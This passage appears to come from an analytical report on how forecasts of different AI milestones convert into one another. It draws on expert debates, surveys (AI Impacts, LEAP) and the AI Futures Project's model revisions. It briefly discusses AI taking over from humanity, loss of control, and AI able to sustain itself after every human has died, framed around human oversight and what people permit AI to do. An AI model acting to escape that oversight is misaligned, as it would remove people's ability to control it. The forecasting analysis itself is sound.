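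The feedback could also be strong inside AI research and weak outside it. Cotra's step from research to production relies on AI that learns new skills from little data. Some workshop participants found it self-evident that AI good enough to automate AI research would have broad abilities. Others thought it would fall far short in other fields unless developers paid to collect data and adapt it to each one. Toner and colleagues add that in many fields even the best experts can't think their way to an answer and have to learn from one experiment before designing the next. If AI needed a lot of data or trial and error, large effects in other fields would lag behind automated research. Disagreement about production is especially wide. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra thinks AI that could sustain itself without people is more likely than not within ten years,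 while the journalist Timothy B. Lee's median is fifty years.

### When a few years is a large error

For all this bunching, Cotra opens her account of the six milestones with a warning. If someone's timelines are only a few years long, she writes, changing the definition of powerful AI "can easily double or triple your median forecast". That may sound like an objection to treating the milestones as close neighbours, but it is compatible with very short intervals. If A is $t$ years away and B follows $D$ years later, the wait for B is longer than the wait for A by a factor of

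$$\frac{t + D}{t} = 1 + \frac{D}{t}$$

The forecast doubles when the interval is as long as the wait for A, and triples when it is twice as long. Here is what an interval of two years does:

| Years until A | Years until B | Increase in the wait |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 22 | 10% |
| 4 | 6 | 50% |
| 2 | 4 | 100% |
| 1 | 3 | 200% |

Cotra's forecasts fit the pattern. In April 2026 she thought research adequacy was at most a couple of years away, and her median for production parity was about six years. Someone who used "powerful AI" to mean production parity would wait about three times as long as someone who used it to mean research adequacy, even though the two dates are only about four years apart. The same four years would add 13% to a thirty-year forecast and would be small compared with the other uncertainties, much as the differences in target were in Epoch AI's review.

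Stronger feedback doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Suppose new evidence cuts the forecast wait for A from four years to one, and the interval between A and B from two years to one. Although the interval has halved, the wait for B has gone from one and a half times the wait for A to twice as long. To keep the ratio steady, the interval would have to shrink by the same proportion as the wait for A. The twenty-month interval in ronbodkin's model is small by the standards of older AI forecasts, but measured from the model's release in November 2026, the two milestones are seven and twenty-seven months away.

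A difference of four years could decide whether a student should start a four-year doctorate on the safety of automated research. The thesis will come too late to help if the milestone that matters to the student is two years away, but six years would leave time to finish and use the results.

Some changes of definition make little difference even to short-range forecasts. Greenblatt gives research parity a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. Redwood Research gives perhaps 26% to a stricter milestone, at which firing all the human researchers would slow AI research by only about 5%. Since AI that meets the stricter definition also has parity, these figures imply that if parity arrives by the end of 2028, the stricter milestone has about an 87% chance of doing so too. A long gap between the two is therefore unlikely on these estimates, although Greenblatt describes them as unstable.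 For a question about 2028, a forecast of one milestone could stand in for a forecast of the other, which would not be true of research parity and production parity.

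## Arguments that economic and physical milestones have separate causes

The case for closely spaced milestones is strongest for AI research, which happens mostly on computers. In other fields, progress also depends on costs, robots, regulation and people's willingness to adopt AI. If these factors change independently of AI's capabilities, the date when AI can do a job is weak evidence about when it will be doing that job.

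### Why AGI might not be a milestone

*AGI is not a milestone*, published by AI as Normal Technology, makes this case at length. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote it after OpenAI released its o3 model in April 2025 and some commentators decided that AGI had arrived. They compare AGI with the atomic bomb, which was a sensible milestone for the Manhattan Project because its explosion was unmistakable and had immediate effects. They expect AGI to be hard to recognise and to have slower effects.

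AGI is hard to recognise under any kind of definition. Some definitions depend on how a system works inside, which researchers can barely observe. Others depend on test scores, which developers can raise without making a system useful. A system could become superhuman at chess just by downloading a chess program. OpenAI defines AGI as outperforming humans at most valuable work, which depends on effects in the world that Narayanan and Kapoor think no laboratory test could measure. Whether AI outperforms a medical researcher, for example, depends partly on whether society lets AI run large experiments on people. On this reading, OpenAI's AGI isn't purely a capability milestone, and nobody could confirm its arrival until AI had spread through the economy.

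The problem is smaller for the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, which has numerical thresholds and a panel to judge them. But the panellists would need evidence from real workplaces, so they might not agree until well after the capability existed. Someone converting from the date of AGI would then have no agreed date to start from.

On this account, even a system that everyone accepted as AGI would change little at first. In a later guide to their views, also on AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from capability to impact into four stages, in which developers build a model, companies turn it into products, people learn to use them, and organisations and laws adapt. Individuals change their habits slowly but fairly predictably, while institutions are much harder to predict. For example, air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology,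 although the drawbacks of not modernising it are plain.

As AI makes some tasks cheap, workers move to tasks it can't yet do, so AI that outperformed humans at most of today's work might not put most people out of work. Narayanan and Kapoor allow that AGI might eventually raise economic growth to about 10% a year, but they think the weakest sector would hold back the rest. They argue that invention alone isn't enough, since steam power was invented in the Roman Empire without causing an industrial revolution.

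Narayanan and Kapoor treat loss of control in a similar way. They distinguish a system's capability, which is its ability to solve a given problem, from its power, which depends on what people allow it to do, such as ordering materials or directing experiments. On this view, a forecast of when AI could take over from humanity, one of the changes Ord plans around, depends on decisions about oversight as well as on the AI. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that people will keep AI under supervision because of business incentives and regulation. They accept that someone could doubt their views on safety and still share their views on the economy.

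They conclude that a company's announcement of AGI should not change anyone's plans. By this reasoning, a labour ministry that wants to turn an AGI forecast into a jobs forecast would do better to study products, workplaces and regulation than AGI.

### How long diffusion takes

Electricity is the standard example of a long lag. In a steam-powered factory, one engine drove all the machines through shafts and belts. Electricity made it possible to give each machine its own small motor, which was better, but factories took decades to make the change, as Newport recounts in *On the Dynamo and Email*, drawing on research by the economist Paul David. The change required rearranging the building and the work inside it, which helps to explain the lag of two to four decades that Sarma and colleagues report.

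According to the IMF's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025), Nicholas Crafts found that steam raised productivity only after 1830, because the industries that used it early made up a small part of the economy. A technology can transform the few firms that adopt it while barely changing national productivity.

The thirty-year lag for electricity starts at adoption rather than invention, so adding thirty years to the date of AGI would leave out the time firms take to start using AGI.

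An obvious objection is that software doesn't have to be installed the way motors were. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* finds that AI is spreading faster than most technologies in history. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, estimates that close to 53% of the population adopted generative AI within three years, a faster uptake than that of the personal computer or the internet.

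Narayanan and Kapoor answer in their guide that having access to AI is different from using it for serious work. A year after ChatGPT reached its first 100 million users, it apparently had only about 200 million. Almost a year after ChatGPT got "thinking" models, which reason before they answer, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. More recent figures also show widespread but fairly light use. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that 62% of people were using generative AI by May 2026, but only a quarter of those users, or about 15% of people, did so every day.

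Current economic statistics don't settle how soon AI will bring a big economic change. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan noted in *AI as Normal Technology* that the writer Derek Thompson accepted their view of the labour market. Thompson cited average rates of economic growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to automation. But Sarma and colleagues describe the productivity J-curve, a hypothesis that firms must invest in complementary changes for a long time before a new technology shows up in national output. If this is right, early statistics would show little effect whether the big change was five years away or thirty.

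Unlike a motor, AI might be able to redesign a factory. Sarma and colleagues set out the argument that very capable systems could adapt to each organisation, learn on the job and solve the problems that delay their own deployment, while competition would push firms to let them. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the important limits are outside the AI, so improving its design won't remove them.

Who is right probably depends on the barrier to adoption. A capable AI could plausibly write a hospital's new software, train its staff and plan the changeover, which might save years, but it couldn't grant itself a medical licence. The delay between capability and impact could therefore shrink a lot in some sectors and hardly at all in others, and a single figure for the whole economy would hide this.

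Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself, and in 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close to that. METR's finding about the faster pace at Anthropic casts doubt on that judgement, but it is evidence about AI research and doesn't show that hospitals will adopt AI any faster.

Sarma and colleagues warn against relying on past gaps. They suspect the question may stay open until people can watch far more capable systems run into these barriers.

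### Whether research or ordinary work comes first

Converting a forecast for automated research into one for automated work might even require subtracting time. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D* describes the usual story as an intelligence explosion followed by an industrial one, and Cotra's six milestones also begin with research. But Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in a 2025 essay for Epoch AI that AI will take over a large share of ordinary jobs before it fully takes over research.

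Erdil and Barnett argue that AI will earn far more by doing ordinary jobs than by doing research, so companies will mostly deploy it for that ordinary work. They estimate that private and public research together added about 0.4 percentage points a year to American productivity growth between 1988 and 2022. Output per hour of work grew by about 1.9% a year, so research accounted for only about a fifth of the growth. The United States also spends about twenty times as much on labour in general as on labour for research.

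They also think research is harder to automate than it looks. They judged that only 6 of the 14 tasks an occupational survey lists for medical scientists require abstract reasoning alone. The others include handling toxic materials safely and preparing tissue samples. They argue that by the time AI could do all 14, it would already have automated many more routine jobs.

The medical example is less relevant to AI research, which needs no tissue samples, so Erdil and Barnett base their argument there on computing power. If progress takes experiments as well as ideas, a huge supply of automated researchers will soon run short of chips. How soon depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily more of one input makes up for a lack of another. One estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing is 0.7. If the value for AI research is similar, an explosion that relied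 on better software alone would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. Erdil and Barnett concede that nobody has a good estimate for AI. Their argument limits how much automated research would speed up AI, but it doesn't imply that automated research will arrive late.

The argument about money is also weaker for AI companies, which may automate their own research because it helps them compete, even if they can't sell the result directly. In early 2026 Cotra wrote on Planned Obsolescence that AI companies were already trying to automate as much of their research as they could. AI could take over AI research before most office work, and medical research after it, so both orders may be right for different kinds of research. Someone converting a forecast of "automated research" would need to know which kind the forecaster meant.

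If Erdil and Barnett are right that job losses will come before automated research, a labour ministry that waited for automated research as its warning would be too late. They also expect those losses to change public opinion well before AI produces explosive growth. If a government responded by restricting AI, it could delay all the later milestones, so the time between the job losses and those milestones would depend partly on politics.

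Erdil and Barnett agree on the order of the milestones but not on their dates. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* compares their forecasts for when American economic growth will exceed 5% a year. Erdil's median is about 2055 to 2060, and Barnett's is 2035 to 2040.

### Robots and tacit knowledge

Self-sufficient AI, which Cotra and Lee debated, is a demanding physical milestone. Cotra defines AI as self-sufficient if it could keep running and multiplying after every human had died. It would have to maintain power plants, mine quartz, make chips and build the robots that do all this. She points out on Planned Obsolescence that capability alone isn't enough. If people still maintained the power plants, AI that knew how to do the work might not have the robots to take over.

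Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years. The industry faces little consumer-protection regulation and is keen on new technology. If suppliers were slow to automate, AI companies could do that work themselves. Her argument doesn't extend to schools or hospitals, which aren't needed for self-sufficiency.

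Lee, who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots, wouldn't be surprised if AI had the intelligence needed for self-sufficiency within ten years. But he gives self-sufficiency itself less than a 10% chance within twenty years, and a 10% or 20% chance of never happening, mainly because of the limits of robots. Today's robots can't match the human hand, which is full of touch sensors and can apply exactly the right force. A human body also lasts for decades, while a prototype robot may cost a million dollars and need repairs after a few days. Even after someone builds a humanoid robot that works as well as a person, Lee expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to make 100 million or a billion cheap, easily repaired ones.

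Lee learned some of this caution from one of his own forecasts. Six years before the debate, he wrote that small delivery robots seemed about to appear on pavements everywhere. The robots worked well, and the company that made them has grown a lot, but they still aren't everywhere, and he can't say exactly why.

Cotra replies that companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year. These aren't very useful yet, and she thinks this is mainly because they have bad brains rather than bad bodies. This is probably their most important disagreement for converting forecasts. If Lee is right, robots will progress on a separate timetable, but if Cotra is right, a forecast of AI progress is also a fairly good forecast of robot progress, because smarter AI would make existing bodies useful.

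Lee and Cotra also disagree about tacit knowledge, the know-how that experienced workers never write down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes, leaving the machines and the textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, since thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating chip production is profitable, and that AI may become good enough at learning to work out what it doesn't know by trial and error.

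Lee describes an easier milestone, in which AI runs a whole society but directs people with cameras and earpieces to do the physical work that robots can't. He thinks this would be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost. Cotra asks whether thousands of people would be enough. Lee suggests it would take tens of millions, because the 1% of tasks that robots can't do is scattered all over the world, in mines, in crawl spaces and up telephone poles.

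If Cotra and Lee both came to believe that AI would have all the necessary intelligence by 2034, Cotra might expect self-sufficiency in about 2036. Lee could keep his median of fifty years, which falls in the 2070s, because he never thought a lack of intelligence was the obstacle.

### A forecast built from ten steps

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, put a number on each separate cause. They wrote for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, and by "transformative AGI" they meant AI that does nearly all valuable human work for less than $25 an hour, deployed at scale by 2043. A machine as intelligent as a person but very expensive to run would be AGI without being transformative. Each probability below supposes that the steps above it have succeeded:

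| Step | Probability by 2043 |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, good robots at scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail it | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| War doesn't derail it | 70% |
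| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% |

Multiplying all ten probabilities gives 0.4%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that any forecast made this way is almost bound to come out low. A forecaster can go wrong by leaving out alternative routes, or by judging each step as if the earlier ones hadn't happened. They say they avoided both mistakes. For example, they assumed that a world with AGI would build chip factories much faster than we do today and would face a higher risk of war.

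Readers may still find these estimates too low. Someone who expects AGI to solve robotics and chip production mostly by itself would put the probability of those steps near 100%. But raising each of the first five steps to 80% only increases the total to about 12%.

Their evidence about what AI can do is out of date. In 2023 they wrote that rapid progress was limited to a few narrow tasks, and that robots controlled by neural networks struggled to shuffle across a room. They listed about thirty predictions of when self-driving cars would arrive, nearly all of which had proved too optimistic, and they doubted that AI drivers would match humans on cost and quality even by 2043. Lee, who is not optimistic about robots, now says that Waymo basically has working self-driving technology, although it will need years to expand. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan wrote of growing evidence that AI agents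 can work on certain kinds of tasks for very long periods with little or no help.

The 16% for running costs also looks dated, at least for programming. Google said that a team of its agents had built an operating system for about $917, enough to pay a person $25 an hour for about 37 hours. Kapoor, Narayanan and their colleagues warn that the instructions were many thousands of lines long and that Google hadn't released the code, so it's hard to tell how much of the work the agents did. Cheap programming also doesn't show that AI could do nearly all valuable work at that price.

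Even if a forecaster today treats the first two steps as certain, the total rises from 0.4% to only 1.7%. Treating the cost as settled too raises it to about 10%. On Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' other numbers, then, affordable AI with all the necessary intelligence would still have only a one in ten chance of transforming the economy by 2043, because of robots, factories, governments and bad luck. Better AI alone doesn't refute those numbers, so a reader who rejects the conclusion has to dispute them.

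### Which conversions the objection weakens most

Few of these obstacles come between an Automated Coder and a Superhuman AI Researcher. Both work on computers inside an AI company, so getting from one to the other requires no robots or customers and little permission from regulators. Forecasters may still disagree by years about the interval, mainly because they disagree about research taste and about how much a shortage of computing power slows research. Getting from either milestone to mass unemployment involves those uncertainties and nearly all the others. A war that cut off the supply of chips could delay both the coder and the researcher without much changing the interval between them.

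However, some milestones labeled "capability" also depend on physical abilities and costs. HLMI in the AI Impacts survey is one, because it requires machines to do every task more cheaply than people, including plumbing and surgery. Converting a forecast of purely cognitive AGI into a forecast of HLMI therefore requires answering all of Lee's questions about hands and repair costs.

Some effects on society could also follow a capability quickly. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that attackers can misuse AI without waiting for organisations to adopt it. A security agency could reasonably assume that the first attacks would come soon after a dangerous capability became available, while a labour ministry would have to allow for anything from a few years to several decades before AGI changed employment.

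## Surveys that asked about more than one milestone

Surveys can show whether experts' dates for different milestones stay a steady distance apart, though not how long the intervals will actually be. AI Impacts asked AI researchers about HLMI and full automation of labour in 2016, 2022 and 2023, with almost identical questions each time. Forecasts for these two milestones should be easy to convert, because the milestones are so alike that the interval between them ought to be close to zero.

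### HLMI and full automation of labour

The 2016 survey went to researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 352 of them (21%) replied. For the 2022 survey, Grace and colleagues contacted a random half of the authors from the same two conferences, and 738 (17%) replied. In 2023 they widened the pool to six conferences and journals, and 2,778 people (15%) replied. Researchers from the original two conferences held much the same opinions as the rest.

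To keep the survey short, Grace and colleagues gave each person a random selection of the questions. They asked most people about HLMI and a smaller group about full automation. The 2023 survey produced 1,714 usable answers about HLMI and 774 about full automation. Comparing the results therefore means comparing the answers of two groups, which doesn't show how long an interval any one researcher expected between the two milestones.

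HLMI covers every task and full automation covers every occupation, but otherwise the two definitions are nearly the same. Both tell respondents to ignore cases where simply being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury. These were the results:

| Survey | Chance of arrival | HLMI | Full automation of labour | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 10% | 2025 | 2036 | 11 |
| 2022 | 10% | 2029 | 2050 | 21 |
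| 2023 | 10% | 2027 | 2037 | 10 |
| 2016 | 50% | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 50% | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 50% | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

Adding the 77-year gap from the 2016 survey to the 2022 survey's HLMI date of 2060 gives 2137 for full automation, 27 years earlier than the date the 2022 survey produced. Adding the 104-year gap from 2022 to the 2023 survey's HLMI date of 2047 gives 2151, 35 years later than the 2023 survey's date. The same conversion gives smaller errors for the 10% dates, 10 and 11 years, but the gaps between those dates are only 10 to 21 years long.

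Multiplying by a fixed ratio is no more reliable than adding a fixed number of years. Full automation was forecast to be 2.7 times as far away as HLMI in 2016, 3.7 times in 2022 and 3.9 times in 2023. Applying the 2022 ratio to the 2023 HLMI forecast gives a date for full automation within about three years of the surveyed one, but applying the 2016 ratio to the 2022 forecast misses by almost forty years.

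Some of this movement may be chance, since only 97 people in 2016 and 202 in 2022 answered the question about full automation. The later fall from 2164 to 2116 was probably real, because Grace and colleagues found a statistically significant drop among the respondents they tested.

### Why the gap is odd

If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, machines that do every task better than people can also do every occupation better. Full automation should then arrive no later than HLMI, so its probability by any given year should be at least as high. Yet the 2023 survey answers give HLMI a 50% chance by 2047, and Tom Adamczewski, who reanalysed them for AI Impacts in 2024, calculated that full automation doesn't reach a 20% chance until 2051.

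Grace and colleagues don't know why. They point out that only the HLMI question included the assumption that science continues "without major negative disruption", so people who expected a war or a collapse might have given later dates for full automation. But this would explain the gap only if respondents thought disruption was very likely. If HLMI has a 50% chance by 2047 without disruption, full automation has at least a 50% chance under the same condition. Its overall chance can be below 20% only if the chance of avoiding disruption is below 40%, so respondents would need to put the chance of a major disruption by 2047 above 60%. That seems too pessimistic for this group, whose median probability of AI causing human extinction or something similar was 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

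Another possibility is that respondents forecast adoption, despite the instruction to think only of feasibility. Sarma and colleagues made that mistake about full automation. Testing the questions on volunteers led Grace and colleagues to think that some people might read adoption into the one about occupations. The RAND report is weaker evidence of how people read the question, because language models drafted most of the text and researchers then checked it. Adoption would have to be very slow to explain the whole gap, which was 69 years in the 2023 survey. Electricity's lag was only two to four decades.

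Respondents may also have pictured physical work when they thought about occupations but not when they thought about tasks. Their other answers give this only limited support. Before estimating when full automation would happen, they named a job they expected to be among the last automated. The largest group of answers was in computing and mathematics (91), followed by the sciences (77) and healthcare (56). Construction and repair work was not among the five largest groups.

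The order of the questions could matter too. Before people estimated when full automation would happen, they estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and thinking about particular jobs may have made them more cautious. A 2016 result fits this explanation. Respondents put the automation of AI researchers 80 to 124 years away, depending on the region where they had studied, while those asked the HLMI question expected machines to do every task in 45 years. AI research is one of those tasks, so the inconsistency appears even for a single job and can't be entirely due to people imagining one last occupation that delays full automation.

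### How averaging affects the gap

The size of the gap depends heavily on the probability chosen. In Adamczewski's recalculation of the 2023 results, HLMI reaches a 20% chance in 2031 and full automation in 2051, a gap of 20 years. At 80%, the dates are 2110 and 2843, a gap of more than 700 years.

Full automation has such a late 80% date because opinion about it is polarised. The curves fitted to respondents' answers suggest that one large group would put the probability of full automation by 2080 or 2100 near zero, while another would put it near 100%. Averaging the two groups gives a curve that rises steeply at first and then hardly at all. Where the curve is that flat, a few people moving from one group to the other can shift the 50% date by decades, which probably helps explain why the date rose from 2138 to 2164 and then fell to 2116. Because the groups disagree so widely, 2116 is also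 a poor summary of what either believes.

The averaging can also shrink the gap. Among respondents who gave a year for each probability, the median answer for a 10% chance was 5 years for HLMI and 40 years for full automation, a gap of 35 years. The published gap at 10% is only 10 years because a minority who expected full automation early made the average forecast earlier.

### What the answer formats show

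If the gap reflects real beliefs about two different events, it is too unstable to use for conversion. If it comes mostly from the wording, little can be inferred from it about how much time will separate the two events, and it isn't good evidence for long intervals in general.

In an experiment within the survey, Grace and colleagues gave half the respondents a fixed set of probabilities and asked how many years it would take to reach each one. They gave the other half a fixed set of years and asked for the probability of arrival by then. The two formats should logically produce the same forecast, but HLMI was 17 years away for people who supplied years and 34 years away for people who supplied probabilities. Since changing the question format doubled the forecast time without changing the milestone, it is more plausible that swapping "tasks" for "occupations" could also have a large effect.

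However, the answer format can't be what separates HLMI from full automation, because respondents to both questions were split evenly between the formats. The gap is also there within each format, as the median answers from 2023 show:

| Question | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
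| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | Not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | Not asked | 10% |

The typical respondent who gave probabilities put the chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within 40 years at 50%, and the chance of full automation within 50 years at 10%. No adjustment for the question format would reconcile these two answers.

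On balance, the evidence favours wording as the main cause. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the two groups held very different views to begin with, and the definitions leave almost no room for a real interval. A separate question is also closer to the HLMI date. Grace and colleagues asked how far AI had come towards human level in the respondent's own area, then extended that rate of progress into the future. The median projection reached human level in 19 years, compared with 24 years for HLMI and 93 for full automation. (This is only a rough check, since it concerns single areas of AI and assumes a constant pace.)

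If wording is the cause, the 69-year gap shouldn't be taken as evidence of long delays between capability and economic change. But a reader still couldn't have worked out the researchers' answers about full automation from their HLMI dates alone, even though the two questions are nearly the same. Asking the same people both questions side by side would show whether they believe in the gap or would change their answers once they noticed it.

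Adamczewski's solution is to pool the answers to both questions, which gives a 50% chance by 2073. He is only moderately confident that pooling is an improvement. If some respondents were thinking about adoption, 2073 mixes a date for a capability with a date for its adoption, and a ministry couldn't use it as a forecast of either.

Newer survey results may help. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts' surveys, wrote in the group's October 2025 *FAQ* that they had run another one in 2024 and that the results were "coming soon". In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still treated the 2023 survey as the most recent large one.

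### Asking about the interval itself

The AI Impacts surveys also asked some respondents to suppose that HLMI exists and to say what would follow. The median chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years was 10% in all three surveys. The median chance within thirty years was 50% in 2016 and 60% in both later surveys. The median chance of a dramatic increase in the pace of global technological progress stayed at 20% within two years and 80% within thirty from 2016 to 2023.

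Over the same period, the forecast date for HLMI moved 14 years earlier, and the date for full automation varied by decades. Müller and Bostrom had surveyed different experts using a less demanding definition of HLMI. They found the same median estimate for two years after HLMI, but a higher one for thirty years after. So beliefs about what happens after HLMI seem steadier than beliefs about when it will arrive.

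This is the best support the surveys offer for conversion, but the resulting forecast would be very loose. On the 2023 medians, vastly superhuman AI has a 10% chance of arriving within two years of HLMI and a 60% chance of arriving within thirty. For an HLMI date of 2047, that means a 10% chance by 2049, a 60% chance by 2077, and a 40% chance of a later arrival or none. The medians may also have stayed steady partly because people favor round numbers. A respondent who finds something unlikely may well write 10% whether they mean 5% or 15%, so the median could stay the same while opinions changed.

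### Automating 90% and 99% of tasks

An older survey avoids some of the problems with HLMI and full automation because it put every milestone to the same people. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, questioned people at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018, and 164 completed the survey. They asked when AI systems would collectively be able to do 50%, 90% and 99% of the tasks that people are paid to do, at least as well as a typical human. Anything that can do 99% of the tasks can also do 90%, so the order of the milestones was never in doubt. These were the median answers, in years from 2018:

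| Share of paid tasks | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 10 | 28.5 |
| 90% | 10 | 25 | 50 |
| 99% | 25 | 50 | 99 |

The forecast gap between 90% of tasks and 99% is 15, 25 or 49 years, depending on the column. The typical respondent apparently thought the last few tasks would take as long as all the earlier ones combined, which is reasonable if those tasks are unusually hard. Adding the middle figure of 25 years to every 90% date would give a 99% date that is ten years too late in the first column and 24 years too early in the last. Doubling the number of years until the 90% milestone works much better, except in the first column, where it gives 20 years instead of 25. It isn't clear how meaningful this pattern is, since so many of the answers are round numbers like 10, 25 and 50.

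Fifteen respondents gave at least one answer implying that AI would never do 99% of tasks, but only six implied the same about 90%. A few therefore seem to have expected AI to reach 90% but never 99%, so no number of years added to their 90% forecasts would give their 99% forecasts.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues also asked about a single, broadly capable system instead of a collection of specialised ones. Requiring a single system added 7.5 years to the median at 90% of tasks. It added nothing to the median at 99%, though the gap was about six years when they fitted curves to the answers and combined them. The effect of this requirement therefore depends on the percentage of tasks in the definition and on how the answers are combined.

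These forecasts predate ChatGPT, so their dates are mainly of historical interest now, but they show how risky it is to compare surveys. The median date for 99% of tasks was 2068, seven years later than the 2016 survey's date for HLMI. HLMI is the harder milestone, since it requires machines to do every task and to do it more cheaply than human workers. The two surveys asked different people, and within Gruetzemacher and colleagues' own sample, people at a conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates than those at the two mainstream conferences.

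### The LEAP panel's forecasts in 2026

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP, its standing panel, about AGI and about METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate. The time-horizon milestone was an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The panel includes superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events, and the institute reports their answers separately from the experts'.

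| Group | Eight-hour software tasks | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2030 | 2050 | 20 |
| Superforecasters | 2028 | 2047 | 19 |

The superforecasters expect both milestones sooner, and the gap between the milestones is nearly the same in both groups. This is only weak evidence for a fixed interval, because the groups are just two years apart on software tasks and three years apart on AGI, so their gaps were bound to be similar. The general public would be a better test, because its median for eight-hour tasks was 2037. If the interval were fixed at about twenty years, the public should expect AGI in about 2057.

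The dates in the two columns also aren't quite comparable. The AGI dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which both groups gave an 80% chance, but the dates for software tasks are unconditional. Dropping the condition widens the gap between the experts' two dates from 20 years to roughly 27. The AGI dates also include whatever time the panellists need to be convinced, while METR can settle the software question by running a test.

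Similar median dates could also conceal very different intervals between milestones, because the difference between two medians is not necessarily the median interval. The experts' uncertainty is also large. Even if the eight-hour-task milestone were certain to be reached in 2030, the middle half of their AGI forecast would range from 9 to 35 years later.

The institute's announcement also describes the milestone in two different ways. The main text sets it as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, but a footnote describes AGI as outperforming "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. A reader who took the date from the text and the definition from the footnote would attach 2050 to a harder milestone than the one in the detailed question.

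The panel's later forecasts may test the interval better, because its forecasts for software tasks quickly became outdated. When the survey opened, the longest time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours, and the experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. If models reach eight hours in 2027, three years ahead of the experts' median, an expert who believes in a fixed interval should also move their AGI date three years earlier. An expert who thinks coding success is weak evidence about the other occupations in the AGI definition could leave theirs unchanged.

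## Forecasters and models that date several milestones at once

An expert on the LEAP panel who believed the interval between two milestones was fixed would have to change both forecasts whenever one changed. The AI Futures Project's forecasters have made this kind of decision publicly. They date several milestones with one model and one set of definitions, and they revised their dates in April, August and November 2026. The revisions show whether the intervals stay the same when the dates change.

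### From an indicator to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model measures capability as effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, as in Cotra's work. To estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive, a forecaster starts with an indicator measurable today, which in the first version was METR's time horizon for coding tasks. The forecaster estimates how fast the time horizon is growing and guesses how long it would have to be for an Automated Coder. The model then calculates how much effective compute that takes and when the leading company will have it.

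In the next stage, AI coders speed up experiments, and AI's research taste, meaning its skill at choosing experiments, improves as effective compute grows. The simulation reaches the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone when AI can match the best human researchers at both research taste and coding. After that, the feedback from automated research builds up or fades, depending on how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Top-Expert-Dominating AI and superintelligence are later milestones in the same simulation.

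Each forecaster supplies a range for every input, runs the simulation many times, and adjusts the results by hand for whatever the model leaves out. The intervals between milestones therefore come from the inputs and the adjustments. Nobody has yet measured the actual time between an Automated Coder and Top-Expert-Dominating AI.

### April: both dates move by the same amount

In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. According to the AI Futures Project, their medians for Top-Expert-Dominating AI also moved about a year and a half earlier. Adding the old interval between the two milestones to each new Automated Coder date would have roughly predicted their new medians for Top-Expert-Dominating AI.

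The interval stayed much the same because the forecasters had learned almost nothing new about it, so this is weak evidence that it is stable. They switched to a newer version of METR's measurements, added three recent models, and shortened their estimates of how long the time horizon takes to double, from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland). These changes all concern the period before the Automated Coder. The only change to what happens afterwards was a small one to Kokotajlo's inputs, which made his takeoff slightly faster.

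Some of the shift came from Kokotajlo changing his mind about which score corresponds to an Automated Coder, rather than from faster progress or a new definition of the milestone. He had assumed that an Automated Coder would need an 80% success rate on tasks that take a person three years, but he cut this to one year after being impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. That removes about 1.6 doublings of task length, so at four months per doubling it brings the milestone forward by roughly six months (ignoring any acceleration along the way).

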